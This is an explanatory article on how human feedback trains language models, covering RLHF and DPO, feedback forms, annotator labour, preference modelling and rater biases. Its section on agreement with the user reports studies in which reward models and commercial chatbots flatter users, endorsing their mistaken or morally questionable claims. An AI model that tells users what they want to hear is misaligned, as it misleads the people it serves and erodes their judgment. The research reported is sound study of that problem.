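# Types of human feedback in AI training, and how preference ratings differ from expert judgments

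## How people's judgments are used to train language models

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by adding one likely piece after another. Human feedback is a person's judgment of the model's output, which a developer records to change or test the model. The judgment can be a click on the better of two answers, a score out of seven, a rewritten paragraph or a page of marking criteria. It may come from a user at home, a paid contractor or a physician. All of these people are annotators, because their judgments become part of the data for training or testing.

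Nathan Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, traces the practice of training AI on human judgments to 2008, when Knox and Stone had people score the actions of software agents, and to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games using people's choices between recordings of play. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019. The method is appealing because many goals, such as doing a good backflip, are easy for people to judge but hard to define in code.

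### From raw text to a chatbot

The first stage of training, pretraining, uses no judgments of answers. A developer runs the model over web pages, books and code and adjusts it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Lambert puts the usual amount of text at five to fifty trillion tokens or more. The resulting base model has learned a lot, but it only continues text. In an example from his talk, a base model given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was" continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

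Fine-tuning on example answers teaches the model to reply to prompts, the text that users type. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on those answers token by token, much as it trained on text from the web. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that became standard for several years and the model built with it, InstructGPT. This fine-tuning stage used about 13,000 prompts.

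Writing good answers is slow, and people recognise a good answer more easily than they write one. So for another 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine answers, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's, using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person picks one answer over the other.

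Reinforcement learning then puts the number to use. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become likelier. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *r* the reward model's score, π the model in training and π with the subscript "ref" the fine-tuned model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point, and β sets how heavy it is. Without the penalty the model could wander into kinds of text that no annotator had judged, where the reward model's scores mean little. OpenAI's 31,000 prompts for this stage carried no human labels at all. People's judgments reached the model only through the reward model, which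 extended them to questions the annotators had never seen.

Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had 175 billion.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets to a similar place with less machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above and solved it on paper. In the solution, the reward of an answer equals

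$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Compare two answers to the same prompt and that extra term cancels. The language model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward model, and a developer can train on the preference pairs directly, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one and giving more weight to pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order. In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, the method did as well as the older pipeline or better. Lambert, who has built several open models with it, credits DPO with roughly 80 percent or more of the final performance at a far lower cost. DPO does away with the separate reward model, but the annotators' choices still decide which way training pushes.

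Two later developments have reduced the role of human preferences. When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or a piece of code that has tests, developers now reward correct answers directly instead of using a reward model, and Lambert sees training effort shifting toward this method. Language models also now make many of the comparisons that people used to make in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that the amounts of human and machine feedback used in the newest models are not public. People now mostly do the work that a program cannot check, which has changed who gets hired to do it.

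### Who does the judging

Users are the largest group of annotators, and most of them give their ratings little thought. Chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and sometimes show two answers and ask which is better. According to Lambert, whether a company trains on these clicks or only uses them to compare models varies by product.

The classic paid annotator is a crowdworker, who can be recruited without professional training in the subject. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about forty such contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful text. The contractors did not need to know medicine or law. They were also not the users who had written the prompts, so they had to guess what each user wanted. Ouyang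 and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure therefore fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than to human values at large.

In 2025 and 2026 much of the paid work moved toward specialists. The Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), published by 凤凰网 in 2026, links this shift to a worry in the industry by 2025 that progress was about to stall. Chatbots trained on crowdworkers' ratings sounded clever but were too unreliable for serious use. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to create one by writing down in strict detail what counts as good work.

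The best-known broker of this labour is Mercor, a San Francisco start-up. Three nineteen-year-olds founded it in 2023 as a recruitment platform, and it reached a valuation of $10 billion in 2025. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of at least about $130 each. The top rates are much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys.

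The term "specialist" covers a wide range of people. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists corporate professionals going through layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job and recent holders of advanced degrees who cannot find other work. One worker in the 凤凰网 article, a former journalist and marketer given the pseudonym Katya, joined a project where several hundred people wrote sample questions for a chatbot, then ideal answers, then exhaustive lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours. The client cancelled the project within days, and Mercor soon moved her to another, where she assessed real conversations, many with users who seemed to be practising their English. She judged the conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions, so the records she produced had little in common with those from the first project.

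### Form, question and person

Katya answered different questions in her two jobs, and she gave her answers in different forms. Every label involves a question, a form of answer, and a particular person answering, but people tend not to distinguish these when they talk about "human feedback."

An example helps to distinguish preference ratings from expert judgments. A user asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. Answer A opens with sympathy for the user's pain and explains itself kindly, but gives a daily maximum twice the correct one. Answer B gives the correct maximum in one curt sentence.

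A lay rater, meaning someone without training in the subject, may well prefer answer A, which has the better bedside manner but gives the wrong dose. A pharmacist asked which answer states the correct dose will pick B. The two labels differ in both who was asked and what they were asked. If the pharmacist were asked which answer she prefers, her reply would be an expert preference, which is still a preference. She might pick B because the error in A alarms her, or A if she took the task to be about bedside manner and did not check the dose. The lay rater could also be asked which dose is correct, and guess. Only the pharmacist's judgment of the dose is an expert assessment, which is a trained person's judgment against a professional or factual standard.

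The same person's labels can mean different things depending on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the team really cared about. A contractor who gives heavy weight to an answer's kindness is following the first instruction but making a mistake under the second. The dataset entry has the same form in both cases, with one answer ranked above another.

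The researchers initially asked contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but contractors had to speculate too much about how someone might use the text. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output denigrated a protected group.

### The forms of feedback

Human feedback can take many forms. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and identified nine dimensions along which feedback varies. Four of them account for most of the differences between the forms used for language models: the annotator's intent (to evaluate, instruct or describe), whether the judgment concerns one answer or compares it with another, how much of the answer the judgment covers, and how many options the annotator has. The table classifies nine common forms by these dimensions.

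| Form | Purpose | Alone or against another answer | What it covers | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Evaluate | Against another | Whole answer | Two, sometimes with degrees |
| Thumbs up or down | Evaluate | Alone | Whole answer | Two, or no click |
| Scale rating | Evaluate | Alone | Whole answer | A handful of points |
| Rating by attribute | Evaluate | Alone | One quality at a time | Two or a handful for each |
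| Marking of reasoning steps | Evaluate | Alone | One step at a time | Usually right or wrong |
| Example answer | Instruct | Alone | Whole answer | Any text |
| Correction | Instruct | Against the model's own answer | The faulty passage | Any edit |
| Written critique | Describe and evaluate | Usually alone | Anything | Any text |
| Rubric | Describe | Alone | One criterion at a time | Any list of criteria |

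In a pairwise preference, the annotator reads two answers, A and B, and picks one. The dataset keeps the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Interfaces often also ask for a rating on a five- or eight-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce this to a plain choice before training. The data then shows which answer the annotator preferred, but not whether that answer is good. As Lambert stresses, "chosen" means better than the alternative shown, and both answers may be right or both wrong. The dataset also omits the reason for the choice, which could be the answer's kindness, its length, or the annotator's false belief about a dose.

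A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes even less effort. The user sees only one answer, say A, and presses a button or, far more often, presses nothing. The dataset keeps the prompt, the answer and a plus or minus. Whether the system asked for the feedback or the person volunteered it, another of the nine dimensions, matters here. Metz and colleagues observe that people who volunteer a thumb tend to be very pleased or very annoyed, so a developer should not interpret these clicks like replies to a direct request. In the dose example, the user asked because he did not know the dose, so a thumbs-up for A expresses his gratitude, but he was in no position to notice the error.

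A scale rating puts a number on a single answer. A lay rater might give A a 6 out of 7 and B a 4, and the dataset keeps one integer for each. Unlike a choice between two answers, ratings show how good the rater thought each answer was. If two answers both score 2, the developer can see that neither is fit to imitate. A developer can also turn ratings into preferences by pairing the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a lower-scoring one. But a single number combines everything the annotator noticed, so A's 6 reflects the warmth and the dose in unknown proportions.

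Rating by attribute splits that number into separate judgments. For each output in their evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues collected an overall score from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no judgments, including whether the answer failed to follow the instruction, made up facts, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. A pharmacist using such a form could give A full marks for tone and also tick "harmful advice". The dataset would then record that the tone was fine and the content was not, and the model could learn from that distinction. This is the first form on the list that records the difference between A and B as a difference in kind. Its accuracy depends on how well the annotator can judge each attribute. A crowdworker can judge tone as well as anyone but needs to look up the dose, and the form does not show whether he did.

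Annotators can also mark each reasoning step in an answer. Suppose answer A shows its working: the milligrams in a tablet, two tablets at a time, one dose every two hours, and the resulting total. The annotator marks only the third step as wrong, because the safe interval is four hours, and the dataset records one mark per step. Unlike a verdict on the whole answer, these marks show where the error is, so the model can be corrected on that step without being penalized for the sound arithmetic around it. The annotator must be able to follow every line, which takes more time than glancing at the result and often requires more knowledge.

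To give an example answer, the annotator writes a reply instead of judging existing ones. The pharmacist writes one that is both kind and correct, and the dataset stores it with the prompt. This feedback concerns an answer the model never produced, which Metz and colleagues call a hypothetical target. The learner can infer that her text is a good way to answer in every respect, including habits of phrasing she did not mean to teach. It gets no information about A or B, or about which mistakes are dangerous and which are merely inelegant.

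A correction starts from the model's own output. The pharmacist takes response A, replaces the wrong dose and leaves the rest. The dataset keeps both versions, so developers can train on them as a pairwise preference for the corrected one. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six forms of feedback in control tasks such as walking robots, and treated the corrected behaviour as the winner of a comparison with the original. In the pharmacist's case, the reason for the preference is visible in the text, because A and its corrected version differ only in dose, whereas A and B also differ in warmth and length. The parts she left alone are harder to interpret, because she may have approved of them or run out of time.

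In a written critique, the annotator explains the problem: "Good tone, but the maximum is twice the safe amount." For a human reader, this is probably the most informative label so far, since it includes the fault, its size and the part worth keeping. But the dataset stores critiques as free text, and reinforcement learning needs a number, so the text has to be converted. Metz and colleagues mention a simple method, a classifier that scores the sentiment of a remark as minus one, zero or plus one. It might well score this critique as zero, because the praise offsets the complaint, and the information about the dose would be lost. A better method, such as having a language model revise the answer in line with the critique, keeps more of the information but adds any errors the model makes.

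A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, each with points. Katya and her colleagues were writing rubrics when they listed what made an answer ideal. For the painkiller question, a pharmacist might write that the answer must state the correct daily maximum, must give the minimum interval between doses, should explain what to do after taking too much and should acknowledge the user's pain, with most of the points on the first two. The dataset stores the rubric with the prompt rather than with a particular answer, so a person or another language model can use it to mark A, B and any later answers without consulting the pharmacist again. The learner gets a verdict on each criterion, and the points reflect how much the pharmacist values a kind tone relative to a correct dose, but an answer earns no points for anything she forgot to list.

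### Feedback as a choice from a set

Nine forms with nine kinds of record look hard to compare. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common description. They wrote about robots, but it carries over to language models if an answer takes the place of a robot's movements. Every piece of feedback, on their account, is a choice that a person makes from a set of options, and the person tends to choose what serves their goals. Two things then define a form of feedback. One is the set of options, *C*, which may be on display or only implied. The other is a grounding function, ψ, which links each option to the behaviour it speaks about. The function is needed because a reward attaches to behaviour, and a button press or a sentence is not yet behaviour of the model. The probability that a person picks option *c* is

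$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \, r(\psi(c))\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\beta \, r(\psi(c'))\right)}$$

Here *r* is the reward, meaning how good each behaviour is in the person's view, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option (this is not the β in the training objective). At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option available. The learner infers the reward from the observed choice, giving more probability to rewards that would have made that choice likely.

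A pairwise preference is simple to describe in these terms. The set of options is {A, B}, the annotator sees both, and the grounding function maps each answer to itself. With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. Writing out the set is still useful because it shows which answers the annotator could not choose. If neither A nor B was both kind and correct, choosing A is no evidence that the annotator would have preferred it to an answer that was both.

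Experiments with human trainers, as Jeon and colleagues note, show that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't simply mark an answer as good or bad. The grounding function therefore maps "up" to the answer on the screen and "down" to the answer the person had expected in its place. A thumbs-down for B means that the user had expected something better, perhaps the same figure in a friendlier tone, not that B is worse than A, which this user never saw. The expected answer doesn't appear in the data, so the developer has to guess it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that if the developer gets an implied set of options wrong, the inference about the reward will be wrong too.

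In the formula, the form of the feedback fixes the options and the grounding, the question and the person determine which reward the choice is about, and the person's skill and care affect β. To combine several pieces of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities, with a separate β for each but one reward *r* for all. This makes sense for a household robot whose only owner gives demonstrations one day and corrections the next. But a lay rater who picks the answer he likes and a pharmacist who checks the dose are reporting on two different rewards. If the developer assumes only one, the formula has to treat the choice of A, the verdict for B, or both as mistakes, even though both annotators may have answered their own question correctly.

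## What a choice between two answers records

Most reward models learn from people's choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance that an annotator chooses A over B depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(r(A) - r(B)\right) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number, here the gap between two answers' scores, into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 percent. Psychologists call this idea the Luce choice rule. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, call it a reasonable hypothesis about how people choose, but only evidence can settle whether annotators choose this way.

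### From choices to scores

Nobody observes the scores directly. The reward model starts with more or less arbitrary ones, and training adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, write the quantity to minimise, the loss, as

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\right)\right]$$

where *x* is again the prompt, and the subscripts *w* and *l* mark the chosen and the rejected answer. If the reward model already puts the chosen answer 3 points ahead, the pair adds only about 0.05 to the loss. If it puts the chosen answer 3 points behind, the pair adds about 3.05, and training pushes the scores hard in the other direction.

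Take the painkiller question again. Suppose 100 lay raters compare answer A, which is kind but doubles the safe dose, with answer B, which is curt and correct, and 75 of them choose A. With *d* for the gap r(A) − r(B), the total loss on this pair is

$$-75 \log \sigma(d) - 25 \log \sigma(-d)$$

The loss is smallest where σ(*d*) = 0.75. The odds are then three to one, so the gap *d* is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the 25 dissenters had also chosen A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and no finite gap would fit best.

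Like a single choice, a score difference of 1.1 doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the predicted probability of each choice unchanged, so scores of 1.1 and 0 fit the choices exactly as well as −50 and −51.1.

The gap also does not show why A won. The reward model gets no label for warmth or dose, so it must learn from thousands of other pairs which features of a text tend to go with winning.

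The figure of 75 percent is also ambiguous, because 100 raters could produce it in several ways. They might all slightly prefer A and choose it three times in four. Or 75 might always choose A because they value kindness, while the other 25 never do because they know the correct dose. Or 50 careful raters might all choose A while the other 50 choose at random without reading the answers, which also gives an expected count of 75.

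Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, worked on the problem of careless raters, for the clicks that users make when ChatGPT shows them two answers. In their model, a user chooses A with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where *p* is the share of people who prefer A when they pay attention, and η, between 0 and 1, is this user's attentiveness. The clicks alone do not separate the two quantities. Fully attentive users with a *p* of 0.6 choose A 60 percent of the time, and so do users with an attentiveness of 0.2 and a *p* of 1. Cai and Li's way out is to generate the two answers with two models of unequal strength. Careful users should then favour the stronger model more often, so a developer can estimate each user's attentiveness and drop the coin-tossers. For this the developer needs to know roughly how often the stronger model ought to win, which Cai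 and Li suggest estimating from a few dozen pairs that engineers or language experts have labelled.

Giving each answer one score also forces all answers into a single order. If A leads B by 1.1 and B leads C by 1.1, then A must lead C by 2.2, and the model predicts that people will choose A over C nine times in ten. People's actual choices don't always fit a single order. If they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can fit all three results. Researchers in machine translation found that pairwise human rankings often failed to produce a consistent order, and *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) applies that lesson to language models.

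### Ties, strength and noise

Annotators often see too little difference between two answers to prefer one. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people who ranked pairs of answers called them equal 30.9 percent of the time. Some interfaces let annotators record a tie. Arena, a public site where users compare models, has a tie button, and a five-step scale has a tie in the middle. Lambert points out that an eight-step scale has no middle, so annotators have to favor one answer. If many indifferent people choose at random, their choices split evenly and the fitted gap between the answers is correctly near zero. But when a dataset has only one label for a pair, that label doesn't show whether the annotator chose at random or had a strong preference.

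Labels such as "much better" and "slightly better" record how strongly raters prefer an answer, which the vote count does not. The gap is 1.1 whether 75 raters slightly prefer A or find B intolerable. Developers usually discard this information by reducing the labels to a plain choice. They could instead require a wider gap for pairs labeled "much better", although raters may differ in what they mean by "much".

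Random labelling errors hurt reward models less than one might expect. Shen and colleagues cite earlier projects in which annotators agreed on 73 to 76 percent of comparisons. They took four public preference datasets, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30 percent of the pairs, and trained reward models on the result. These models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy. The painkiller example shows why. Flipping 30 percent of the votes at random cuts A's total from 75 to about 60 and shrinks the gap from 1.1 to 0.4, but A still leads. Shen and colleagues saw the same shrinkage in their reward models, whose predicted probabilities moved closer to 50 percent. Accuracy tests mostly miss this shrinkage because they only check which answer comes out ahead. Errors that all lean the same way do more harm, because more data makes the reward model more confident in them.

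### What sways people apart from quality

The best-known bias is annotators' tendency to favour longer answers. Formatting such as headings and bullet points can also sway them. Lambert adds prefix bias, where the opening of an answer counts for too much, and notes that users can think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. He considers length and formatting easier to handle than most biases. A developer can count words and bullet points and correct for them in training.

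A confident tone is harder to measure. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, while a separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each answer contained. The crowdworkers rated answers rather than choosing between them, but both groups could rely on the same surface impressions. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most, much more than factual errors or misrepresenting the text in the prompt.

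The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers' ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. That alone proves little, since good answers may simply sound more confident, so the researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. Crowdworkers had missed factual errors throughout, and more of them in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

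### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. Lambert considers it one of the harder biases because it reflects a human trait that labelling instructions rarely cover.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether preference data encourages sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic released in 2022, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A simple statistical model predicted the choices from these features. It got 71.3 percent of unseen choices right, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always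 the strongest. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that probability.

The same team also had crowdworkers compare two answers to each of 266 misconceptions: a persuasive one that endorsed the user's mistake, and one that corrected it and explained why. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained partly on crowdworkers' choices, did worse. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time, and above an explained correction for 45 percent of the hardest misconceptions. The crowdworkers were judging responses to someone else's mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so their errors probably came more from not knowing the answer than from enjoying the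 flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 participants each discuss a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. They set the chatbot either to affirm the participant's actions or not to. Participants with the affirming version rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again than the other participants. They also rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Their ratings of the chatbot reflected how the conversation felt much better than how it affected them.

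Commercial models already behaved somewhat like the affirming version. The team found that, across 11 of them, AI endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the figure at 49 percent in the version that *Science* published under the same title. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found too little evidence to conclude that annotators like agreement and that their choices therefore turn models into flatterers. They do not count agreeing with a user who is right as sycophancy, so an LLM judge (a language model that marks answers in place of a person) recorded both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set of 299 items, the judge matched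 the majority verdict of three human labellers 92 percent of the time. Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | Who chose | Both answers equally agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
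| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | 39.6% | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 51.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 69.8% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had analysed, the chosen answers are more agreeable mostly where the user's claim is valid. The worrying figure is the 23.4 for Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where people judge answers to their own prompts and favour support for moral claims that deserve pushback. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, slightly penalised such support. The preference for agreement therefore seems to depend heavily on who chooses and what they are asked to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims, where agreement is rewarded for good reasons,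 may still learn to agree in general. Training is not the only cause of inappropriate agreement. In tests of 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user before the question raised it by about 7 points.

### Answers without a preference behind them

In the cases so far, the annotator has a preference that something distorts or hides. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that sometimes the annotator has no preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same survey question months apart. They had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to AI training and sort annotators' responses into four kinds.

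A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and is just completing the task. It carries no information about values, so the developer should drop it or give it little weight. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information, but different wording could have produced a different answer. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task itself, such as when the annotator misreads the instructions or skips the text. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's actual values or tastes, though it may be only half-formed.

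One label looks the same in all four cases, so the diagnosis depends on asking again. Ghafouri and colleagues describe four tests of consistency:

- Temporal consistency: the annotator judges the same item on another occasion. Low agreement suggests a non-attitude.
- Framing consistency: the annotator judges an item with the same meaning in different words. Low agreement suggests a constructed preference.
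- Order consistency: the annotator sees the same two answers in reverse order. Changed choices suggest a shortcut, such as picking whichever comes first.
- Cross-item consistency: the annotator judges different items that involve the same value. Unrelated answers suggest that the annotator has no settled position on it.

For choices between two answers, the score on a repeat test is the share of repeated items on which the annotator makes the same choice again. Choosing at random would score about 50 percent. Repeats would help explain the ambiguous 75 percent in the painkiller example. If each rater leaned mildly toward A, raters would match their own earlier choices about 62 percent of the time. If they formed two firmly opposed groups, they would match every time. If some were careful and others chose at random, the careful raters would score near 100 percent and the others near 50.

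No such test can detect annotators who consistently interpret the same question in different ways. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both can pass every check. Detecting the difference takes interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

To see how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. They found 44 cases where one annotator had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good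 role model, an answer that a reader could find either balanced or evasive.

The 25 of 44 is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all labels. The classification also depends partly on the researchers' view of whether anyone could have a preference about the content, which helps explain why they classified every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude.

The other dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts chosen because people were likely to disagree about them. The annotators' education and their experience of toxic content explained part of the disagreement, so not all of it is noise. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7 percent of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points out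 of 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the group's verdict. For each annotator, they compared how much the ratings varied within one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of the same annotator's ratings. Someone with a steady view of a theme should vary less within it. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The main reported result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6 percent of prompts. The detailed simulation, which drew panels of five annotators, found a smaller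 effect. Using only consistent annotators flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11 percent, and using only inconsistent ones flipped it on 11 prompts. Adding the two counts gives 28, which is close to the reported 18.6 percent.

The measure also has a weakness. Prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so an annotator who carefully separates mild cases from severe ones may look inconsistent, while one who rates everything near 100 looks consistent. Still, the 13-point difference suggests that inconsistency is not just random noise that averages out. Screening recruits by age, education, politics or the other recorded traits would not solve the problem, since those traits barely predicted who was inconsistent.

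Defenders of ordinary preference data can reasonably reply that an unstable choice can still be useful. If someone chooses A in 75 percent of contexts, that is a weak preference with a measurable strength, which the Bradley-Terry model was made to handle. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but they object that the same 75 percent could come from people with no preference, or from a feature such as wording or order that the model should not learn. They also accept that choices are probably stable when one answer is clearly better, and that much preference data is of this kind. How often choices between two answers are non-attitudes remains unmeasured, because both of their datasets consist of scores out of 100, and people in PluriHarms judge prompts, not answers. The team also hasn't shown that filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

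### What preferences measure well

Preferences are strong evidence when the developer wants to know how the annotator reacted. A reader knows best whether an explanation was clear to her, a joke was funny or a reply sounded cold. Cai and Li call users the best experts on answers to their own questions, which seems right for matters of taste, tone and clarity. Preferences are also strong evidence of a related reaction, satisfaction in the moment. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues liked the affirming chatbot more, so a company can use their preferences to learn which version people enjoy.

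People are also more reliable at judging what they can see on the page. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, agreement between crowdworkers (where 1 is perfect) was 0.94 on whether an answer had refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. The 75 raters who chose the kinder painkiller answer were right that it was kinder, so a developer who wants the correct dose in a kind tone can learn about the tone from them.

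## Scores on a scale, and why they conflict with choices

A scale rating gives each answer its own number, so a developer can train a reward model to predict that number instead of which answer a rater would prefer.

### From a rating to a training target

Statisticians call this regression: fitting a model so that its output comes as close as possible to a recorded number. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover first rescaled ratings from 1 to 7 onto a range from 0 to 1. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 6 does the job, so a lay rater's 6 for answer A becomes 0.83 and the 4 for answer B becomes 0.5. If *a*′ is the rescaled rating and *f* the reward model's raw output, the loss is

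$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sigma(f(x, y)) - a'\right)^2\right]$$

The sigmoid maps the output to the same range as the rating. The loss reaches zero for A when *f* is about 1.6 and for B when *f* is 0. If several people rate the same answer, the best prediction is the average of their ratings, so ratings of 1 and 7 produce the same target as two 4s.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict helpfulness on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). Its predictions mostly stay in that range and mean the same thing whatever the prompt, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. Their best model trained on choices between answers gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7 on a standard benchmark. An answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse, so these scores can only rank answers to the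 same prompt.

Scores that can be compared across prompts can also mislead. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but only 0.27 after he removed differences between prompts. About three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, some of which drew weak answers from every model. Picking the top-scoring of four answers achieved only 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick.

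### What a 6 means

People use the same scale differently. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's ratings with the rounded average of three others, the typical difference was 1.08 points on the seven-point scale. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), scores for the same answer varied more between people than when one person rated it repeatedly, and the researchers suggest treating gaps of 5 to 10 points out of 100 as ties.

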